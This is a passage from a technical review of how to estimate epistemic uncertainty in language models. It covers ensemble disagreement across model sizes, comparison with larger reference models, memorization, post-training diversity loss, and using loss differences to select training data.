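The bound could become looser as models grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports an "epistemic uncertainty collapse" in toy regression problems and image classifiers, where disagreement faded as the models became more complex. Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a large network acts as an ensemble of smaller ones. If a network in effect averages 100 independent estimates, its prediction has a hundredth of the variance of one estimate. Two such networks will nearly agree, even if all their estimates share a large error.

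*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* proves a related result for random-feature regression, a simple model of a neural network in which only the last layer learns. According to the paper, the variance among large models of this kind measures the expected effect of adding capacity, not uncertainty in any conventional sense. This is a smaller problem when comparing model sizes, because the effect of capacity is one of the things the comparison is meant to find. But the result gives no reason to expect disagreement to reveal missing data.

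Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement in 72 comparisons among public language models with 7 million to 671 billion parameters. In 28 comparisons, the models differed only in their seed, and in 27 they were reruns or had slightly different training recipes. The other 17 involved larger changes, such as pairing a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of about the same size. Members of a small ensemble lie closer to their own average than to the average of a very large one, so the researchers multiplied each spread by $S/(S-1)$, where $S$ is the number of models in the ensemble. This doubles the spread for a pair.

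As Kirsch's work would suggest, disagreement in large language models shrinks with size. The spread fell with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$. The exponent $\gamma$ was between 0.118 and 0.200 for the public families and 0.082 for a family of small models that the team trained to predict text one byte at a time. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces the spread by 17% to 37%. At the central estimate of the irreducible loss, the invisible part, which is the error that disagreement misses, fell faster than the spread in every family. Its exponents were 0.170 to 0.326, so a tenfold increase in size reduces it by 32% to 53%.

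The exponents are rough. For Pythia, $\gamma$ is 0.138 across five sizes but 0.200 without the two smallest. Disagreement seems to decline slowly because of difficult tokens. When the researchers grouped tokens by OLMo-7B's output entropy, disagreement fell fastest in the low-entropy groups, so harder tokens made up a growing share of the total.

### How much stays invisible

The visible share is the spread divided by the members' average excess risk, so it depends on the assumed irreducible loss. The table gives the visible share for the smallest and largest ensembles in three families, calculated from the measured losses and spreads. The members of each ensemble differ only in seed. DataDecide is a family built for comparing training datasets. The three floors are the low, central and high estimates of irreducible loss from the earlier extrapolation, in nats per byte.

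| Ensemble | Floor 0.260 | Floor 0.317 | Floor 0.334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14M | 7.2% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Pythia, 405M | 9.1% | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| DataDecide (C4), 7M | 4.8% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| DataDecide (C4), 1.3B | 8.3% | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Delphi, 447M | 7.6% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| Delphi, 9.7B | 8.7% | 12.6% | 14.4% |

Disagreement revealed at most 15.1% of the excess risk in any of the seed ensembles. That maximum came from a pair of 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models from an older release, at the most favorable floor. Comparison with a better model revealed far more. For Pythia 405M, disagreement revealed 9% to 12% of the excess risk, while comparison with Qwen2.5-72B revealed 59% to 76%.

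The upward trend also depends on the floor. If the irreducible loss were zero, the visible share would fall with size in all the public families. The trend reverses at a floor between 0.144 and 0.204 nats per byte, depending on the family. The lowest plausible floor is 0.260, so it is fairly certain that the share rises with size, but less certain how steeply. Extending the public families' curves to a trillion parameters gives visible shares of 17% to 33% at the central floor, and 10% to 42% over the whole range of plausible floors. This extrapolation also assumes that the spread and the invisible part each follow a power law. If the total excess risk followed one instead, the predicted share would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible.

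A developer with a fixed budget could train either an ensemble or one larger model as a reference. The one with the lower loss reveals more of the members' excess risk. On ordinary text, most ensembles had a higher loss than a single model with the same total number of parameters and the same training data. For pairs of Pythia models, the fitted laws predict that the ensemble would begin to have the lower loss at between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. On specialized text such as chess games and chemical formulas, where spread could be several times higher, many ensembles already had the lower loss.

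Ensembles that take less compute to train show even less disagreement. One shortcut is to train a single model part of the way and then continue training it several times, each with the data in a different order. In the byte-level models, branching halfway through training is predicted to lose about 63% of the spread of fully independent runs. Some developers train only small add-on weights for each member, a technique called LoRA. In members that branched late, this reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four.

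Rewarding disagreement during training doesn't solve the problem either. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added such a reward to late branches, the spread increased to 2.3–2.7 times its former value, but the members' average loss rose by 93% to 106% of the added spread, so the pool hardly improved. Most of the extra disagreement came from new errors and revealed little of the existing error.

### Spread against entropy and a probe

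Even if disagreement misses most of the excess risk on average, it could still identify the contexts where excess risk is high. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this against output entropy and a probe. The quantity to predict at each context $x$ was the members' average KL divergence from a larger reference model $r$:

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathrm{KL}\big(r_x\,\|\,q_{s,x}\big)$$

The references were MPT-30B for Pythia, OLMo-7B for DataDecide, Qwen2.5-72B for Qwen and a 25-billion-parameter Delphi model for Delphi. The ensembles had three members, or two for Qwen. Each family's test used 1,280 contexts taken from 40 passages of recent web text.

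The researchers computed entropy from one member and used the same member's activations as input to the probe. For spread and entropy, they fitted a straight line to convert each score into a predicted divergence. The probe was a linear regression modeled on the one Ahdritz and colleagues used. The researchers trained it on 1,152 contexts and used another 384 to choose the layer and decide when to stop training.

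The table gives the share of the variance in $e(x)$ that each method explained at the largest size tested. A negative value means the method's squared errors were larger than those from always guessing the test set average.

| Models | Spread | Entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410M | 35% | 27% | 10% |
| DataDecide, 598M | 27% | 13% | −8% |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 14B | 54% | 10% | −135% |
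| Delphi, 9.7B | 35% | 12% | −159% |

Spread was the best predictor in all four families, and its lead over entropy was widest in the two families with the largest models. This is good evidence that disagreement contains information about individual contexts that a single model's entropy lacks.

Part of spread's lead follows from how $e(x)$ is defined, though. The identity above also holds when the reference replaces the true distribution, so $e(x)$ equals the uncorrected spread plus the pool's divergence from the reference. Spread is therefore part of the quantity it is used to predict, even if the reference is poor. Spread also uses every member's prediction, as $e(x)$ does, while entropy and the probe use only one member. The Qwen result is harder to interpret because the two models come from different generations, so their disagreement partly reflects different training data.

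The probe's scores don't refute the earlier results, in which linear probes reached AUCs of around 0.9. A linear probe has a weight for every activation it reads, so it has thousands in the larger models, and 1,152 contexts are too few to determine them well. The original probes had far more text to draw on. A probe that always output the average would have scored about zero, so a score of −159% indicates a bad fit and doesn't show that the activations lack the information.

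The task was also different. The original probes only had to rank clear cases within a narrow entropy band. The newer probe had to predict the size of a divergence on unfiltered text, where predictions on the wrong scale are penalized even if they rank the cases correctly. Removing the band also made the task easier for entropy. The test does show that a probe is a poor choice when labels are scarce. A straight line fitted to spread needs very few labels, but it requires running two or three models on every token.

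For the byte-level models, which had at most 51 million parameters in this test, entropy predicted the divergence better than spread did at every size. A likely reason is that most of a small model's uncertainty is epistemic, so its total uncertainty is a decent guide to the epistemic part. At the central floor, excess risk makes up about 65% of the loss for the smallest Pythia models but only 29% for the largest Delphi models.

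### Comparing whole answers from different developers

Models trained by different companies on different data should share fewer errors than models that differ only in their seed. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) use such models in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* to catch confident errors, which entropy and repeated sampling miss. A model that answers "Finland" every time it is asked which country Lake Vänern is in looks certain, but other models may give the correct answer, Sweden.

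Their method needs only generated text, so it also works without access to probabilities and with models whose vocabularies don't match. A separate program converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the similarity $s$ of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Let $a$ and $a'$ be two answers from the target model and $b$ an answer from another model. Then

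$$U_{\text{self}} = 1-\mathbb{E}[s(a,a')],\qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1-\mathbb{E}[s(a,b)],\qquad U_{\text{epistemic}} = U_{\text{total}}-U_{\text{self}}$$

If the target's answers have an average similarity of 0.98 to one another and 0.60 to the other models' answers, the self term is 0.02, the total is 0.40, and the epistemic estimate is the difference, 0.38. Hamidieh and colleagues call the self term aleatoric uncertainty, although it mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as output entropy does.

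They tested five chat models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks that included trivia, translation, mathematics and summarization. To keep the computation equal, they compared ten answers from the target with two from each of the five models. A larger model judged which answers were right. Across all tasks and models, the AUC for detecting wrong answers was 0.707 for the self term and 0.746 for the total. The average gain in AUC from using the total was largest on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts (0.15), followed by CoQA, which has conversational questions (0.14), and translation from German (0.13).

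The epistemic term was most useful among the 5% of answers with the lowest self term, where wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic estimates than right ones. The total also outperformed the self term for two older commercial models on short factual questions, scoring 0.70 versus 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.58 versus 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Some of these AUCs are imprecise because the models made very few errors. With 100 prompts per task, the models got 93% to 97% of the CoQA questions and 91% to 97% of the translations right, so each model made only three to nine errors on each of these two tasks. The pooled gain of 0.04 is more reliable than the large gains on individual tasks.

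Disagreement is also misleading when many answers are acceptable or when the other models are worse than the target. On a summarization task, Qwen2.5-7B wrote acceptable summaries 48% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% for the other four models. The AUC of its epistemic estimate was 0.31, which is worse than guessing. Across tasks, the estimate worked best where the models tended to get the same questions right and worst where they succeeded on different ones, because a correct answer then looks doubtful when it differs from the other models' wrong answers.

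The quality of the comparison models matters. When Hamidieh and colleagues compared Mistral 7B with a single other model, even a model less than half its size helped, but larger and more capable models helped more on trivia questions.

Comparing models from different developers can't detect errors that all the models share. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the average AUC rose only from 0.53 to 0.56. The researchers attribute this small gain to questions with several valid answers. Shared misconceptions would also limit the gain, because models that all repeat a popular falsehood don't disagree.

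### Estimating a large model's uncertainty with small ones

All the comparisons so far use models at least roughly as good as the target. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a large model's uncertainty from several small ones. Many systems already run a small draft model beside a large one to save time. The draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass.

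Let $q_1,\dots,q_K$ be the drafts' predictions, $\bar q$ their average and $p_T$ the large model's prediction. The estimate is the drafts' average divergence from the large model, which splits into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p_T) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{disagreement among drafts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p_T)}_{\text{distance from the large model}}$$

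In the main experiment, the large model was Llama 3.1 8B and the drafts were six versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers trained the drafts on different parts of the large model's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, because drafts trained on the same data ended up too similar. For $p_T$, they used a model trained to imitate the average prediction of several copies of the 8B model with random noise added to their weights.

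Disagreement among three such noisy copies served as the correct value of the large model's uncertainty. Training the drafts reduced the typical error of their estimates from 0.327 to 0.204 and raised the rank correlation from 0.878 to 0.917. But it did not help them detect wrong answers, with an AUC of 0.785 for the untrained drafts and 0.784 for the trained ones. TokUR, which runs noisy copies of the 8B model itself, scored 0.782.

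The compute saved depends on the size of the drafts. By parameter count, six 3B drafts and one pass of the large model used 8% more compute than TokUR's three passes, though the paper also gives a figure of 25% less. Six 1B drafts used 42% less and had an AUC of 0.778, but their estimates of the uncertainty itself were much less accurate.

The values this test treats as correct are doubtful. Noisy copies share all of their training and vary only around one solution, so they are even less likely to expose a shared error than models that branch late. Closely matching their disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a method measures what the large model doesn't know.

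The second term can also attribute the small draft models' epistemic uncertainty to the large model. Suppose the drafts split their probability evenly between Sweden and Finland, while the large model has learned the country and gives Sweden 99%. The usual comparison would count the resulting distance of 2.3 bits as the drafts' epistemic uncertainty, but here it counts as the large model's. If the large model hasn't learned the country either and also outputs 50/50, both terms are zero.

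## Where the larger model gives the wrong answer

A larger model is usually closer to the true distribution than a small one, but it can be further away at a particular token. If the larger model is confident where human text varies, the comparison wrongly attributes the smaller target model's uncertainty to a lack of knowledge. If the larger model is uncertain where only one continuation is right, the comparison wrongly treats the target's uncertainty as natural variation in text. A procedure that examines only tokens where the target is uncertain also misses those where it is confident and wrong.

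### Memorized text

Suppose a programmer fills a test file with random digits. Each digit has an entropy of $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, and a target that gives every digit a probability of 10% is right. A reference that trained on this file may have memorized it, and will then give the correct next digit a probability near one. The comparison labels all 3.32 bits as epistemic, although training on other text would never help the target predict these digits. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such a passage from a fact the target hasn't learned.

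How often this happens depends partly on how much a model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings of tokens. Such strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can do better than guessing only by memorizing them. The amount memorized rose with the number of strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the setup, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorize random labels.

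At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing one random digit takes roughly one parameter. But training sets have far more tokens than models have parameters. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity comes to 0.002 bits per token, enough for one random digit in every 1,700 tokens if it stored nothing else. A model 100 times larger, trained on the same data, could store one in 17. They found that models trained on real text memorize until their capacity is full, then increasingly replace memorized details with general patterns. Memorization should therefore be uncommon in ordinary text and concentrated in passages that occur many times, such as software licenses and famous quotations.

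To separate memorization from good prediction on real text, the same researchers used a larger model. If the model under study gives a passage $x$ the probability $q(x)$ and the larger one gives it $r(x)$, the amount memorized is

$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2\frac{\max\{q(x),\,r(x)\}}{r(x)}$$

This is the number of bits by which the smaller model predicts the passage better than the larger one, or zero if it doesn't. A similar calculation could screen a reference model by comparing it with another strong model that did not train on the passage. If the reference model gives a digit 99% and the other model gives it 10%, the 3.3-bit gap suggests that the reference model may have memorized the digit. The gap could also mean that the other model lacks a relevant fact, so the check depends on how much that model knows. Using text written after the reference model's training cutoff is still safer.

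### Facts that neither model has learned

The opposite error occurs when the larger model has learned no more about a subject than the smaller one. The Wikipedia articles that Ahdritz and colleagues used include short entries on sub-districts of Yemen, which contain little besides a location and a population. One gives the population of Qarhd and al Fardat as 2,623 at the 2004 census. Another, on a sub-district with 3,527 inhabitants, is among their examples of text where LLaMA 30B's predictions of what came next were uncertain.

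LLaMA processes numbers one digit at a time. A target model that has never learned a village's population can do little better than assign 10% to each possible final digit, so its entropy is again 3.32 bits. This time all of the uncertainty is epistemic, because the census settled the digit. But if the reference model hasn't learned the figure either, the digit ends up in the catch-all "aleatoric-like" class. The expected loss difference is then zero, which is a valid but uninformative lower bound on the target's excess risk.

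Making the reference model larger reduces the problem slowly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data, and Wikidata covers only some of the facts that people write about. An easy precaution is to treat names, dates and digits in the aleatoric-like class as unresolved, since these tokens are the most likely to have one right answer. Another option is to take a sample of these tokens, give the reference model a document that contains the answer, and see whether the model's entropy drops.

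### Confident errors

Lake Vänern is in Sweden. If the target model assigns 99% probability to Finland instead, its output entropy is about 0.08 bits, so a test limited to predictions with entropy between 2 and 3 bits excludes this error. Ahdritz and colleagues accept this because they assume the target is rarely "delusionally confident".

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that supports the assumption for questions with one right answer. It starts from the fact that the excess risk on such a question is the loss on the right answer. A model that is 99% sure of a wrong answer gives the right one a probability of at most 1%, so its loss on that question is at least 6.6 bits. If the model's average loss is 0.6 bits, at most 9% of its answers can be errors of this kind. If it is also this confident half the time, at least 82% of its confident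 answers must be right.

That bound allows many confident errors, and it no longer holds when a question has several good answers. If two answers are equally common and the model assigns one of them 99% probability, its output entropy is still 0.08 bits and its excess risk is 2.3 bits, even though the answer it ranks first is acceptable.

The remedy is to compute the KL divergence or the loss difference at every token, including those where the target is confident. This takes almost no extra compute when both models have already processed the text. If the reference gives Sweden 99% and the target gives Finland 99%, the divergence is about 6.5 bits. Neither measure will detect a misconception that both models have learned.

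### References trained as assistants

Post-training can make a reference model confident for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Suppose writers choose among six names equally often for the heroine of a fairy tale, and the target model predicts exactly that. The target's entropy is 2.58 bits and its excess risk is zero. If the reference is a chat model that gives one name 98% probability and splits the rest evenly among the other five, the reference's entropy is 0.19 bits, low enough for the LLaMA labeling procedure to classify the target's uncertainty as epistemic.

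Several 2026 studies find this kind of narrowing in what post-trained models write. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked pairs of base and instruction-tuned models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre varied. The instruction-tuned models' stories varied much less. Their variety also shrank as the models grew, with one exception among the models and sampling methods. Using a larger chat model as the reference could therefore make the labels worse.

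*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced the loss of diversity to particular training stages across 15 tasks. In a model trained to reason before answering, imitating example answers removed 45% to 80% of the base model's diversity. In an instruction-following model, the same stage removed 8% to 73%, and training on preferences removed a further 2% to 63%. A version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 71% to 105% of the base model's diversity. The loss therefore depends on the training recipe and the task.

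The evidence suggests that less variety takes a model further from human writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave base and post-trained models the same human-written openings. In every domain, human continuations overlapped most with existing text, followed by those of base models and then those of post-trained models. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared versions of the OLMo model continuing stories from *The New Yorker*. On its measure of distance from human style, the base model scored 0.24, the version trained on example answers 0.41, and the later versions 0.52 to 0.53.

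Base models didn't match human variety either. In the same study, the base model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did, while the final versions varied only about half as much as the human authors. Some of the base model's excess variety may come from errors that accumulate when it writes at length.

All four studies examine text that models wrote, whereas a reference only has to predict text that people wrote. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that the median output entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers, but 1.74 nats on human web text without the formatting that marks a conversation. Part of this gap is expected, because a model's own answers consist mostly of tokens to which it gave high probability. Still, a chat model seems to be far less certain of the next token on an ordinary web page than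 in its own replies. None of these studies measured how many labels would change if a chat model replaced its base version as the reference.

The loss difference shows this problem, as it does with any overconfident reference. In the fairy-tale example, its expected value is −4.1 bits. A developer can compute the average loss difference for each group of human text and reject a reference with a higher loss than the target's.

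The better remedy is to use a base model, if the developer has released one. Llama 3.1, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are all available as both base models and assistants, and the base versions of the latter two had the lowest losses in the estimates of irreducible loss. A more capable model that is available only as an assistant may be a worse stand-in for human text than a less capable base model.

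### Comparing models with many people

Psychologists measure how much the next word in a sentence varies with a cloze test, in which people see the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who give it. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared Pythia models' predictions with people's answers to 3,085 sentence openings, each completed by at least 100 people. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often wrote "hive", while the 2.8-billion-parameter model ranked "swarm" first.

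Larger models agreed better with people, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Removing duplicates from the training text also improved agreement, while the longest training slightly reduced it. These results support the assumption that a larger model is a better stand-in. However, even the best model's probabilities correlated with the human ones at only 0.49. Words chosen by three in four people received an average probability of about 25%.

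If the human answers were the true distribution, that shortfall alone would imply an average excess risk of at least 0.79 bits at such points. With all the other words merged into one outcome, the KL divergence from 75/25 to 25/75 is 0.79 bits, and splitting them up again cannot reduce it. A reference like this would place many fairly predictable tokens in the aleatoric-like class.

A calibrated model could also produce the shortfall that Jacobs and Grobol describe as apparent miscalibration. Testing calibration means taking the words to which the model gives a certain probability, such as 25%, and checking how often they occur. Jacobs and Grobol instead selected words that people gave 75% of the time and looked at the model's predictions. In the earlier example with true distributions of 90/10 and 10/90, a calibrated model that can't distinguish the two contexts gives 50% to a word whose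 true probability is 90%. The shortfall may therefore come from a similar failure to distinguish contexts.

The human data also have limits. A word with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 answers. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), which uses the same collection of answers, finds that models and people agree less on low-probability words, and suggests that the sparse human data may be part of the reason. People guessing how a psychologist's sentence continues may also choose different words from people writing the web pages that the models learned to predict.

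Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, estimate how much outputs vary beyond what the prompts explain, using a collection of prompts with one output each instead of many outputs per prompt. By this measure, models' outputs are systematically less varied than the training data. This need not conflict with the cloze results, which point toward too much spread, because a model can spread its probability too widely over the next word and still write passages that are too similar overall.

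### Tests with known answer distributions

A more direct test of a reference requires questions with known true distributions. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to write such questions from Wikidata but failed, and they suggest that narrower categories and prompts written by language models might work better. Even if their attempt had succeeded, it would have shown only whether a question had one answer or several, not the probability of each.

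Tomov and colleagues estimated the probabilities by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the subject of the question. When the question asked for an essential component of the fire triangle, they found 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gives probabilities of about 35%, 36% and 29%. They annotated 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They measured each model's epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from these probabilities to the model's own distribution over answers.

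The table shows how well four methods ranked questions by this divergence, on a scale that works like AUC. The ranges cover three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers treat TriviaQA questions as having a single answer. Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers after grouping those with the same meaning. The ensemble combined the three models.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
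|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.61–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.80–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.66 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Methods that did well on trivia performed close to chance when several answers were possible, and many of them ranked the most ambiguous questions backwards. This is strong evidence against judging a method only on questions with one answer, but weaker evidence against the probes that Ahdritz and colleagues trained, because those probes had an easier task and more text to learn from.

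The experiment didn't include a larger reference model, but researchers could use the same data to test whether one comes closer to the annotated probabilities than the target model does. Those probabilities are approximate too. Counting mentions in a different collection of web text gave similar values, but how often an answer is mentioned may differ from how often people would give it. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown models approach these frequencies as their training data grow.

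In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) estimate that even in TriviaQA about 16% of questions are ambiguous. They found that uncertainty scores predict errors better on unambiguous questions, and they propose estimating ambiguity separately and giving the scores less weight where ambiguity is high. This improved error detection, but ambiguity is hard to detect. For Llama 3.1 8B, classifiers reading the activations identified ambiguous questions with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and only 0.49 to 0.60 on two other datasets.

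In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that generate fictional companies, paper submissions and security audits. Hidden factors fully determine each outcome, and a short memo reveals only some of them. Because the researchers know how often each combination of factors occurs, they can calculate the exact probability of the outcome given the memo. For example, one memo describes a healthcare company that has strong cash flow and limited access to refinancing during a recession. The company's chance of default within a year is 12.3%.

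A model's excess risk is its KL divergence from the true probabilities, so calculating it doesn't require an estimate of the irreducible loss. The researchers tested 16 models, giving each one 25 example memos with known outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities on paper submissions and Sonnet 5.5 came closest on the other two tasks, so no single model would have been the best reference for all three. The tasks have only two outcomes and follow invented rules, so the ranking may not carry over to predicting ordinary text.

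### Determined but out of reach

Some text is fully determined by what comes before it, but no model in the comparison can predict it. A hash is a string of digits that a program calculates from a file, and changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely. If a document contains a short message followed by its hash, the message determines every digit. The true distribution over each digit therefore has zero entropy, so all of a model's uncertainty is excess risk. Language models that predict the next token directly will give the 16 possible digits about equal probability, so the target and the reference both have an entropy of about 4 bits per digit and the label is aleatoric-like.

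Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, provide a definition that fits this case better. They ask how well anyone could predict the data with a limited amount of computation. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, let $P^*$ be the one that minimizes its own length plus the expected loss on the data $X$:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\;\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}$$

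The expected loss of $P^*$ is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to an observer with that much computation. The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that observer can learn.

A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits, shows how much the time limit matters. If the seed is 128 bits long and the output is a million, the output's ordinary entropy is at most 128 bits. After the first few hundred bits, only one seed is likely to fit, so the rest is determined. But finding that seed could take up to $2^{128}$ guesses. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy of a secure generator's output is almost as large as the output itself, and its epiplexity is close to constant. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe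 but haven't proved.

A message followed by its hash is different, because an ordinary program can calculate the hash in a fraction of a second. But a language model performs a fixed number of steps for each token, which is too few to calculate the hash unless the model has learned some shortcut. Finzi and colleagues note that their definition also works with limits other than time, such as a restriction to one class of functions. They also note that letting a model reason step by step may change what it can predict.

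Researchers disagree about what to call such uncertainty. Some call it aleatoric if it remains for the best model in a chosen class, while others reserve the term for uncertainty that no possible model could remove (reviewed in Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025). Uncertainty about the hash is aleatoric under the first definition and epistemic under the second, on which excess risk is based. Comparing two language models can apply only something like the first definition. When both models are uncertain, the token is unknowable to models of that kind, size and training, but it may be knowable to something else. If the reference model could run a program before answering, it could predict the hash of a visible message, but a randomly generated password would stay as uncertain as before.

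## What the comparison is used for

Developers estimate the gap between a small model's predictions and a better model's to choose training data, to decide when to pass a query from a cheap model to an expensive one, and to generate text faster. Suppose a small model gives each of three continuations a probability of one third in two different contexts. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", only Sweden is right, and a larger model gives it 98% and the two wrong countries 1% each. After "Vänern is", writers choose equally often among three words, and the larger model also gives each word one third.

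| | "Vänern is the largest lake in" | "Vänern is" |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's output entropy | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Expected loss difference (choosing training data) | 1.56 bits | 0 |
| Gain in the chance of matching the text (handing over) | 65 points | 0 |
| Chance that the larger model accepts a drafted word (faster generation) | 35% | 100% |

The entropy is the same in both contexts, while every measure of the gap tells them apart.

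### Marking and resampling risky tokens

Ahdritz and colleagues propose three uses for a probe that detects where a larger model would be confident and the target model is not. A program could highlight the flagged tokens for the reader, or go back a few tokens and sample again. Developers could also fine-tune the target to avoid such tokens, much as they already train models on human feedback. In ordinary post-training, human graders can penalize only the errors they notice, whereas a probe could also flag guesses that no grader can check.

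Resampling from the same distribution doesn't make the correct answer more likely. If the program deletes "Finland" and draws again, the chance of getting "Sweden" is still one in three. To avoid guessing, it has to go back further, to "Vänern is", and look for a continuation that doesn't depend on the missing fact, such as "a large lake". The text would then contain fewer errors but also fewer facts. Looking up the answer or querying the larger model would avoid that loss.

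Ahdritz and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and don't measure how many false statements any of the three uses would prevent. The closest evidence comes from studies that used answer keys or web searches instead of a larger model's entropy. Obeso and colleagues built probes that flag invented details, which resembles the highlighting proposal. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline to answer, which resembles the fine-tuning proposal, but the model still made most of its errors of association.

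### Choosing training examples

Much of the data that developers collect from the web teaches a model little, because the model has already learned it or because it is noise. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, looked for the examples that would most improve predictions on a separate holdout set. Training on every candidate to find out would be far too slow, but Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. If $D$ is the data seen so far and $H$ the holdout set, then for a candidate input $x$ with label $y$,

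$$\log p(H\mid D, x,y) - \log p(H\mid D) = \log p(y\mid x,D,H) - \log p(y\mid x,D)$$

Here $p(H\mid\cdot)$ means the probability of the holdout labels given their inputs. The left side is how much the candidate would help predict the holdout set. The right side is how much the holdout set would help predict the candidate, which is a difference between two losses. A final simplification replaces the model trained on both $D$ and $H$ with one trained on $H$ alone:

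$$\text{reducible holdout loss} = \underbrace{L(y\mid x;D)}_{\text{current model's loss}} - \underbrace{L(y\mid x;H)}_{\text{reference's loss}}$$

This is the loss difference between a target and a reference. (The paper calls the second term the irreducible holdout loss, but it is one model's loss on one example, not the entropy of the true distribution.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reference model on the holdout set and record its loss on every training example.
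2. Draw a large random batch of training examples and compute the current model's loss on each.
3. Subtract the recorded losses and keep the examples with the largest differences, by default the top tenth.
4. Update the model on those examples, then draw another batch.

The difference between the two models' losses is small for an example the model has already learned, because its current loss is low, and for a mislabeled example, because its loss is high under both models. The table shows the final accuracy of image classifiers trained with different selection rules. Clothing-1M contains a million clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabeled. The researchers gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images random labels.

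| Examples chosen | Clothing-1M | CIFAR-10 with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Highest current loss | 65% | 28% |
| Lowest reference loss | 48% | 62% |
| At random | 70% | 85% |
| Largest loss difference | 72% | 91% |

Selecting examples by either loss alone was worse than selecting them at random. High current loss, like high entropy, doesn't distinguish what the model has yet to learn from what nobody could predict. On Clothing-1M, selection by loss difference reached the best accuracy of random selection in 18 times fewer training steps, averaged over several network designs. It reduced computation by a smaller factor, 2.7, because the method must score ten examples for each one it trains on.

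The reference for Clothing-1M was a small network with an accuracy of 62%, while the target eventually reached 72%. A weak reference suffices because the method needs only a ranking. No model can predict a random label, so even a poor one has a high loss on mislabeled examples. A weaker reference does make the ranking less accurate, however. On an easier task, Mindermann and colleagues compared their scores with a compute-intensive approximation of the ideal ones. The rank correlation was 0.63 when the reference learned only from the holdout set, and 0.51 when they also made the reference smaller.

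The method can also be used without a holdout set, by splitting the training data in half and training a reference model on each half. Each reference model then scores only the half it hasn't seen, because a model that had memorized a wrong label would make that label look learnable.

### Choosing tokens

In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the same difference to single tokens. They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on mathematical web pages and tracked the loss on each token. The loss fell clearly on only 26% of tokens, stayed low on 51% and rose on 12%. They attribute the persistently high loss on the remaining 11% to aleatoric uncertainty, though a larger model might have learned some of these tokens.

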